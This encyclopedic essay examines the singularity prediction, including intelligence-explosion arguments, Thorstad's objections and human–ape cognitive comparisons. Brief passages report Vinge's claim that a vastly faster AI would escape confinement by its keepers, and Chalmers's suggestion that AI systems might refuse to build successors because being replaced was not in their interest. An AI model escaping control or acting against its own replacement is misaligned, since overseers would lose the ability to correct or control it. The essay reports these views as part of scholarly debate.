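# Sharing the World with Far More Capable Minds: The Singularity Prediction and the Intuition That It Would Be Traumatic

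## The prediction and where it came from

The singularity prediction is the claim that machines will one day exceed humans in intellect by about as much as humans exceed other animals, and that people will have to live alongside them. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed versions of it since the 1960s. Most of them expected the gap to widen quickly once it opened, because designing machines is itself intellectual work, and a machine that was better at it than people are could design a better machine than people can. Evidence about AI can support or undermine these claims, but it cannot settle what sharing the world with such minds would be like. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, among others, has voiced the intuition that it would be traumatic even if the machines never hurt anybody.

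*Human-level AI* is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual activity. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers roughly defined "far" as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine could outdo every living scientist and still fall well short of this standard, and Chalmers called such a machine AI+. The definition depends only on behaviour, so a machine can meet it whether or not it is conscious. It also assumes that one can measure intelligence and compare it between very different systems, which Chalmers admitted a critic might deny.

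*Recursive self-improvement* means AI contributing to the design of better AI, which then contributes more to the next design. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that speeds up and carries machines far past human ability. The first can happen without the second, though people often treat them as the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist with the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Below that number, the chain dies out even if the individual improvements are clever.

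### What people mean by "singularity"

The word "singularity" covers several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that writers kept conflating them, and he sorted them by their best-known advocates.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees the singularity as part of the history of technology, with superhuman machines as a milestone in an acceleration that began before anyone thought of them. People use each generation of tools to build the next, so the rate of change keeps rising. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would mean about 20,000 years of progress, at the 2001 pace, in the twenty-first century. The essay's best evidence comes from 49 historical calculators and computers. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two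 years until 1966, and every year by the time Kurzweil was writing. The rate of progress across all technology is harder to measure than computing speed, because Kurzweil counts paradigm shifts, and deciding what counts as one takes judgment.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, used "singularity" to mean a limit on foresight. Once minds greater than ours drive events, human models of the future stop working. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where it will move, you would have to play as well as it does. Vinge was inconsistent about how strict the limit is. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he called everything beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge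 (2005) said only that what comes after is less knowable than what came before. The later claim is much easier to defend, and it allows for some forecasting.

The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in which machines design better machines. His claim does not require technology in general to be accelerating or the outcome to be unpredictable. Chalmers takes it as the core sense of "singularity".

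The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, conflict in their strong forms. A forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 assumes that the curve will keep its shape after smarter-than-human machines take over the engineering. If Good was right, the curve should bend sharply upward at that point, and if the strong version of Vinge's claim is right, nobody can predict its course after that. So even a long, smooth trend in the price of computing is rather weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

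Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a quantity that goes to infinity. Chalmers shows how the prediction could take that form with an example in which AI designers of human ability double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called *singular growth*. It is a property of the equation, and physical limits would stop any real process long before it reached infinity. Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates stay finite, and Vinge says that nothing need become infinite, so the impossibility of infinite growth does not refute either of them.

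### How the idea developed

The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of one of the founders of computer science. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Later writers often quote this as the first statement of the prediction, but that reads a good deal into it. The remark is a single sentence, paraphrased from memory, in a passage about whether future generations will still care about science, and it does not mention thinking machines.

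Von Neumann came closer to the prediction in the late 1940s, in separate work on how machines could build other machines. He concluded that a machine below a critical degree of complexity can only build machines simpler than itself, while above it each machine can build a more capable successor, and the process can become "explosive". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) quote the relevant passages in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Good would later describe much the same loop, but von Neumann was working on theory and was not forecasting that anyone would start it.

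Good (1965) made the prediction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. This argument takes up a few lines of a paper that is mainly about a theory of how the brain works. Two other claims in the paper get less attention. The paper, which is the founding text of the subject, opens by asserting that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good also guessed that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural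 circuitry. That guess looks good, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, though his expectation of success within the twentieth century does not.

Vinge reached the idea through a problem in writing fiction. In *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a passage quoted in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that machines smarter than people would make the future impossible to extrapolate, so that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. Vinge also gave the prediction its name. Von Neumann's remark, as Vinge later explained, was about technology simply becoming too advanced to follow, but Vinge attributed the break in history to technology producing something smarter than a human being.

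Earlier writers who made this prediction had given little reason to expect the event at one time rather than another. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate when it would happen. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, began with the retina, the best-understood part of the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying roughly ten results a second, and a computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one comparable result. The retina therefore does the work of about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor between these, 10,000, and estimated that the brain does the work of ten trillion instructions a second. The price of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he could estimate when a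 machine of that power would become affordable.

The multiplier is the weak point, because it is a compromise between two figures that differ by a factor of a hundred. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says his own estimate rose from one trillion operations a second in the early 1970s to 100 trillion in the 1990s. Even with a computer that matched the brain's raw power, people would still need to work out how to program it. Still, the calculation gave people an estimate to debate, and Vinge cited it.

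Moravec was mostly cheerful about the outcome. His 1988 book *Mind Children* describes a future in which humanity is "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and presents this as a kind of inheritance. But he thought a long life would lose much of its point if we had to spend it staring stupidly at our machines while they explained their discoveries to us in baby-talk. So he proposed that people find a way to gain minds like theirs.

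The best-known statement of the prediction is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which Vinge presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. He allowed for several routes besides AI: computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. His main addition was a correction to Good. Vinge wrote that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits, robins or chimpanzees can use people as theirs.

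Good's proviso about docility treats the machine as an instrument, so we ask what it will do for its owner, but Vinge's comparison with rabbits makes us ask what will become of us. The comparison is incomplete as an argument, because rabbits did not build human beings, whereas people would build the machine and could try to shape what it wants. Vinge knew this objection. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines or binding them with rules. Vinge replied that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out, and that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would then favour. Neither reply is a proof. But "tool" is an odd word even for the machines Vinge described in the case where everything goes well. He imagined a willing servant with a thousand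 times our abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over, and he called a world of such beings one "filled with benevolent gods".

Kurzweil accepted that the machines were coming but disagreed with Vinge's conclusions. He argued that people can say meaningful things about life after the singularity because they can reason abstractly. He also argued that the new minds would not be alien, because people would merge with their technology and the resulting intelligence would still be human civilisation. The second argument answers Vinge only for people who merge. Kurzweil wrote that to those who stay as they are, the superhuman intelligences would appear as "transcendent servants", meeting every need with a trivial share of their capacity, which is very close to Vinge's benevolent gods.

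Yudkowsky's contribution was to treat the machine's goals as a separate engineering problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human one, how far those differences depend on its designers, and what design would make it benevolent. Separating a machine's goals from its capability lets us suppose that the goals are good and ask what is still troubling about the capability. Hofstadter's intuition is about that case. Few academics were discussing the question in those years. Chalmers noted in 2010 that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums and in popular books, and listed Hofstadter among the exceptions because he had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

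As of December 2026, parts of the prediction are no longer hypothetical. The strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, so AI already helps design better AI. They are less reliable on open-ended work, where no test can settle whether an answer is right, and no publicly known system far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual activity. The process of AI improving AI also still depends on people. Zhang and colleagues reviewed language-model systems that revise their own prompts, code or internal settings, and found that most stop improving after a few rounds and still rely on tests that people have written. Superintelligence and an intelligence explosion that would produce it therefore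 remain forecasts.

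## The argument that machines would not stop at our level

Good's case for an intelligence explosion is short enough to set out in four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

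The first three steps hold together. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can build better machines than people can, then it can build a machine better than itself. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But the other steps are not enough to establish step 4. A machine that beats us at everything will produce better designs than ours, but its successor might be only slightly better than it is, and the next improvement might be smaller still. A machine could also improve at most things without getting better at designing machines. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, point out that today's AI agents can get better at their tasks without getting better at producing further improvements.

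Step 1 is also odd because it starts from a superintelligence, so it cannot explain how anyone would get one. A more useful version has to start from a machine only a little better than people.

### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers supplied that version in 2010, with three premises.

1. Equivalence: before long, there will be human-level AI.
2. Extension: soon after that, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
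3. Amplification: soon after AI+, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Both timescales were cautious compared with earlier forecasts.

Chalmers gave two arguments for equivalence. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate a machine. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and in 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The premise looks much less speculative now. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein,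 Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as human-level AI.

The case for extension depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not extendible. Chalmers pointed out that better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. Machine learning, which companies use to build today's leading systems, is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run the process for longer.

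Anyone who rejects extension has to explain why progress would stop at our level in particular. Perhaps humans are close to the most intelligent that anything can be, or perhaps our ability to create intelligence runs out just as we match ourselves. Either would be quite a coincidence. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because digital minds can use extra computing power in ways that brains cannot. They can think faster, hold more in working memory, and copy themselves along with everything they have learned. A more specific worry is that developers will run out of good human data to train on. But a system can also learn from its own attempts at tasks, in simulations or in the real world, and Genewein and colleagues think this could overcome the shortage fairly smoothly.

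Amplification is harder to support. Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as a series of steps. Humans build a machine that is more intelligent than they are by some ratio, say 10 per cent. That machine builds one that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, and so on until the result is a superintelligence. Each step depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He described this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In 2012 he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper and was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on this assumption.

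A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the thesis. If the human designers are at level 1 and each generation gains 10 per cent, the level after *n* generations is 1.1 to the power *n*. It doubles in a little over seven generations, passes 10 at the twenty-fifth and passes 100 at the forty-ninth. (Chalmers offered a hundredfold increase as an example of what might count as superintelligence.) If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, the level is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never exceeds about 1.214. The machines could then improve forever without getting more than about 21 per cent above their human designers.

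The level can also rise without limit while the gains shrink, as it does if the *n*th gain is 10/*n* per cent (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), but reaching 100 would then take more than 10¹⁹ generations. A critic therefore only has to show that the gains shrink fast enough, even if they never stop. For the defender's argument to work, proportionality would have to hold for only about fifty generations, or fewer if each gain is larger.

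These percentages also depend on the scale. Chalmers noted that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore limited the argument to measures that roughly match our intuitive sense of intelligence. For critics who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, he also restated the argument without mentioning intelligence. This version starts with an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can write a program that is better still at programming. If that ability explodes, so will any other ability that reliably rises with it. Chalmers found this more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy. The restated argument fits the present fairly well, since AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build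 it. But the correlation between abilities could fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which AI rapidly gets better at finding improved algorithms but not at the broader range of economically valuable work.

### What could stop it

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles by which part of the argument they undermine. Structural obstacles mean that there is no self-amplifying ability. Intelligence may have a ceiling not far above our level, humans may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish, as in the halving case. Correlation obstacles mean that some ability does explode, but the abilities we care about do not grow with it. He reserves the term "defeaters" for the remaining obstacles, where the ability to build more capable machines exists but nobody uses it.

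Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might prevent it. AI+ systems might decline to build successors, because their designers made them unwilling or because they worked out that being replaced was not in their interest. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, though he doubted that governments could prevent AI+ indefinitely. A single AI+ keen to build successors could be enough to overcome these defeaters if it came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to block it.

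### Thorstad's five objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the growth assumptions behind amplification. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude beyond us.

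He begins by arguing that accelerating growth rarely lasts through several orders of magnitude, so a prediction that it will needs very good evidence to be credible, and a recent run of fast growth is not enough. In 1960, a well-known model extrapolated the world population trend of the time to infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

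This burden is heavier for those who claim a faster explosion. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Predicting such growth would require extraordinary evidence. Chalmers only needs the growth to happen over decades. Thorstad himself calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty. He considers this too slow to be what most authors mean by an intelligence explosion, but the distinction would hardly matter to people living through it. So the objection is much stronger against the fastest scenarios than against the prediction that a very large gap will open.

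Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that using AI researchers would not help, because the problems themselves are harder, no matter who works on them.

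Chips nevertheless kept improving on schedule throughout that eighteenfold fall, because companies kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and he is probably right about human researchers, since better chips do not produce more engineers, whereas better AI does provide more and better AI researchers. Progress will speed up if this research force grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Cunningham and colleagues say that this requires a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, after allowing for both effects and with outside inputs such as human labour and chips held fixed. They estimate that AI is currently below that threshold but moving towards it. An explosion is therefore possible despite diminishing returns, but not certain.

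Another objection is that bottlenecks could limit the speed-up. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Designing AI involves many steps, and some, such as building chip factories, are slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. One can fairly reply that a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous and that an obvious bottleneck attracts effort to remove it, but much of the objection remains. Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could hold the loop back, including data, computing power for experiments, and human judgement about which ideas are worth trying. A shortage of any one of these could stall progress even if everything else went well.

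The fourth objection concerns physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat when engineers push too much energy through them, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Those on the other side accept that limits exist, but Chalmers sees little reason to think human brains are anywhere near them. Progress in AI also depends less on transistors than one might expect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, while the efficiency of algorithms improves threefold or more. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically arrived alongside growing supplies of compute, so the trend in algorithms might not continue if computing power per dollar stops improving.

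Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require resources to grow faster than exponentially.

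This is a strong objection to anyone who treats hardware trends as a measure of intelligence. But "linear" depends on the scale, just as proportionality does. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which an extra 400 points means roughly ten times better odds against the same opponent. A straight line in Elo points is therefore an exponential curve in the odds of winning. Neither scale is the true one, so the game results do not show whether intelligence grows slowly or quickly. The loop depends on how much further research a given improvement makes possible, which chess ratings do not measure.

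Thorstad's most effective criticism is of the positive case for proportionality. Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

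Bostrom's argument has a similar weakness. In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to *I*, which gives ordinary exponential growth. To get singular growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that the rate is proportional to *I*². He supports this by claiming that computers had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. But the semiconductor figures show that effort rose greatly, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

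The argument for an explosion therefore depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, and as of 2024 defenders of the thesis had given little evidence for it. Thorstad's objections show that philosophical argument cannot settle how quickly returns diminish and that somebody has to measure it, but they do not refute the thesis.

### Large gaps without a feedback loop

A large gap could also open without an intelligence explosion, just as steam engines became far stronger than people without designing better steam engines. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby (1956) observed that people had used machines far stronger than their own muscles for more than a century, and he saw no reason why machines should not surpass their brains by as much.

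Google DeepMind's *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, new technological paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. These can run in parallel. Only the last requires AI to improve itself, although self-improvement would speed up the other three.

Scaling is the easiest to put numbers on. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give a tenfold annual increase in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Ten more years of that growth would be enough to run ten billion copies of today's AI for every copy running now. Spending cannot keep growing at that pace for long. But even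 if it stays flat, they expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand in ten years. The effect on capability is much less certain. Capability might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each further gain of the same size might take ten times as much effective compute as the last.

Large numbers of copies could matter even if no single copy were a genius. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A large enough organisation of human-level AIs, working fast and sharing what each of them learned, might conceivably meet that standard. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that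 even human-level AI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Chalmers's definition, which compares a human with a mouse, is harder to meet by adding copies.

Three of the four routes in Vinge's 1993 paper involve people or their biology. He thought that computer networks and closer links between people and machines, which he called "intelligence amplification", would probably reach superhuman ability more easily than AI alone, because humans already have the parts that are hardest to design. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His forecast about intelligence amplification has not held up well so far, as AI has advanced much faster than brain implants or genetic enhancement. Chalmers expected a biological core to limit how fast and how far an enhanced mind could go, and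 saw enhancement as at best a first stage.

These routes do not rely on the proportionality thesis, but some of Thorstad's objections still apply. Ideas can get harder to find, and chips can reach their physical limits, whoever is doing the research. The routes require ordinary progress to continue well past human level, which is a weaker assumption than an explosion, and they would probably take longer. Enhancement could also put some people on the machines' side of the gap, because Chalmers measures superintelligence against humans as they are now. People with sufficiently powerful implants would count as superintelligent, and people without implants would live alongside them as well as the machines.

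## What a gap like that between humans and animals would consist in

Vinge compared people living beside superintelligence to rabbits living beside people, and Chalmers used a mouse in his definition of superintelligence. People differ from rabbits and mice in so many ways that we can learn little from these comparisons about what the machines would have that we lack. Comparing humans with the other great apes is more useful, because their bodies, senses and brains are much like ours, yet only humans have built cities and particle accelerators. Whatever made that difference is a clue to what a machine would need to be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

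### What separates people from other apes

The most obvious difference is that human brains are about three times as large as those of the great apes. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, against an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas. But size alone cannot explain the gap, because an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as ours and has 257 billion neurons. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports only 5.6 billion in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer responsible for much of reasoning and planning. A chimpanzee has about 8 billion neurons there, a gorilla or orangutan about 9 billion, and a human about 16 billion.

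We have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, a modest ratio for so large a difference in achievement. People also differ from one another by about as much. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies in which the counts varied between individuals by 100 per cent or more, in one of them from 10 to 25 billion. Even if measurement error accounts for some of that spread, people at the low end do not live like chimpanzees, so the number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation.

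The human brain also seems to be built like other primate brains. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it follows the same scaling rules and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. Some of its proportions do differ. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees.

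Behavioural tests give more surprising results. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social, such as following a person's gaze or working out what somebody was trying to do. The table gives the share of trials each group got right.

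| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall and did far worse with the stick. If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have led on both kinds of task. Their biggest lead was in copying a solution somebody had shown them. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised skills for learning what their group already knows, and that these skills appear early in life and make our other abilities possible.

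Human adults would beat adult chimpanzees on far more than social tasks, but the study tested toddlers, so it cannot show how much of that later lead comes from culture and how much from a brain that is still maturing. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which may have favored the children, although the apes were bolder in the test room. Because the children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, Herrmann and colleagues allow that the distinctively human skill may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. In *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, de Saint-Laurent (2015) argues that an earlier book by Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who co-wrote the study, understated the social skills of other apes.

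Still, the results are hard to fit onto a single scale of intelligence with chimpanzees just below humans. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* makes the same point about mammals generally, rejecting descriptions of primates as uniformly "more intelligent" than other species.

### A better brain or a better culture

One explanation of human success is that each of us has a better brain than other animals do. In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that humanity is dominant because its brains are ingenious, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. On this view, a threefold increase in neurons and a few changes in proportion were enough to turn apes into a species that could reach the moon.

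The other explanation is *cumulative culture*. Many animals learn from each other, but humans also improve what they learn and pass on the improved version. Tomasello and his colleagues called this the ratchet effect. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* explains that people often inherit more this way than any one generation could have produced. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is also well known for defending this view. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, attribute the ratchet effect to the social life of hunter-gatherers, who move often between camps and cooperate with people outside their families. History gives the view a good deal of support, since people twenty thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today but could not have built a computer.

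But an animal can benefit from culture only if its brain can learn from it. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with humans, yet they solved only a tenth or less of the problems whose solutions they had just watched. The two explanations may also be hard to separate, because individual and collective intelligence may have developed together. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a critique of Bostrom's later book on superintelligence, suggests that our ancestors became individually clever because they needed to model one another to plan together.

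If humans left chimpanzees behind mainly because of better brains, then one machine with a moderately better design than ours could leave us about as far behind. If the main cause was culture, a single brilliant machine would achieve much less on its own, and more would depend on how well machines can build up knowledge and share it. Machines have large advantages here. People have to compress what they know into speech or writing, and others have to reconstruct it. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies of an AI can share what they learn directly, by pooling the adjustments that training makes to their internal settings. They think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent machines would eventually develop much faster than ours.

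The culture view also gives a reason to doubt the animal analogy. If apes became human by crossing a threshold below which knowledge mostly does not accumulate, then much of the gap comes from a threshold we have already crossed. Today's language models started above it too, because they learned from human writing. People could also learn from the machines' discoveries, at least those they could understand, whereas chimpanzees cannot learn from our physics. There may be further thresholds above us, but the comparison with apes gives no evidence of them.

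### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book, summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes three ways a machine could be superior to us. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, though it need not be faster than we are at the things we can do.

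Electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons, so a machine could think much faster than a person, though the speedup may be smaller than that because a machine may need far more operations for each thought. Adding more people or machines helps most when they can divide a task into parts and work on them at the same time. Ten people searching the internet for a fact would find it only a little sooner than one, whereas one person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Large organisations also tend to react more slowly than the people in them. Quality is the hardest of the three to describe. Bostrom explained it by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

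Bostrom thought that any of these forms could eventually produce the others, for example if a fast mind spent its extra time designing a better one. In his terms, they have the same *indirect reach* but differ in *direct reach*, the problems each can handle as it is.

Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in 1993. He called a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed "weak superhumanity". At a million times normal speed, it would live through about 19,000 years in one week of ours, and Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. A dog's mind running a million times faster would get through a thousand years of dog life in under nine hours, but Vinge doubted that those years would add up to a single human insight. He thought the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. In his view,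 most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

The example works because dogs, unlike people, do not build on one another's discoveries. A society of human-level minds running a thousand times faster than ours could do a thousand years of thinking in a year, although its physical experiments would take as long as ever. To us, the result might look much like a difference in quality. A scholar from 1026 would find modern physics baffling, even though physicists have brains like his. But speed cannot produce an idea that no human-like mind could form in any amount of time, and nobody knows whether any important ideas are like that.

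Current AI systems clearly have some of the first two kinds of superiority. A language model can read several books in seconds, and its operators can run many copies of it at once. Genewein and colleagues list examples of what this makes possible. AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It has found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In mathematics, one AI system produced hundreds of manuscripts in a single batch. Today's models are still not speed or collective superintelligences in Bostrom's full sense, since they lack some abilities that people have.

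Whether they show superior quality is more debatable. AI has proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, something human experts had not managed to prove. But a correct proof does not show whether the system used a better kind of thinking or made a huge number of fairly ordinary attempts while remembering most of the literature. Bostrom's phrase "in practice" further blurs the line between speed and quality, because if it means within a human career, a fast enough system would count as having superior quality.

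The superiority is also uneven. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that performance may level off on other tasks. Machines might also end up thinking differently from us, not just better. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, simplified models of the world partly because they can communicate only slowly. A machine that can transmit everything might never need such models, and might not learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to give AI some of our abstractions, though it is unclear whether these are enough.

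### How wide the human range is

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky calls the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein, parochial. When he lectured on the intelligence explosion, he drew a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a large empty space to the right. He put the two humans almost in the same place because, he argued, they have the same brain parts with perhaps some minor genetic differences, so the distance between them is tiny "in the space of brain designs". Hofstadter saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit and told Yudkowsky that it looked wrong. He thought Einstein should be far off to the right.

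The disagreement affects how long people would live with machines that are roughly their equals. If Yudkowsky is right, a machine that matches a dull person will overtake Einstein soon afterwards, so that period will be very short. If Hofstadter is right, it could be long.

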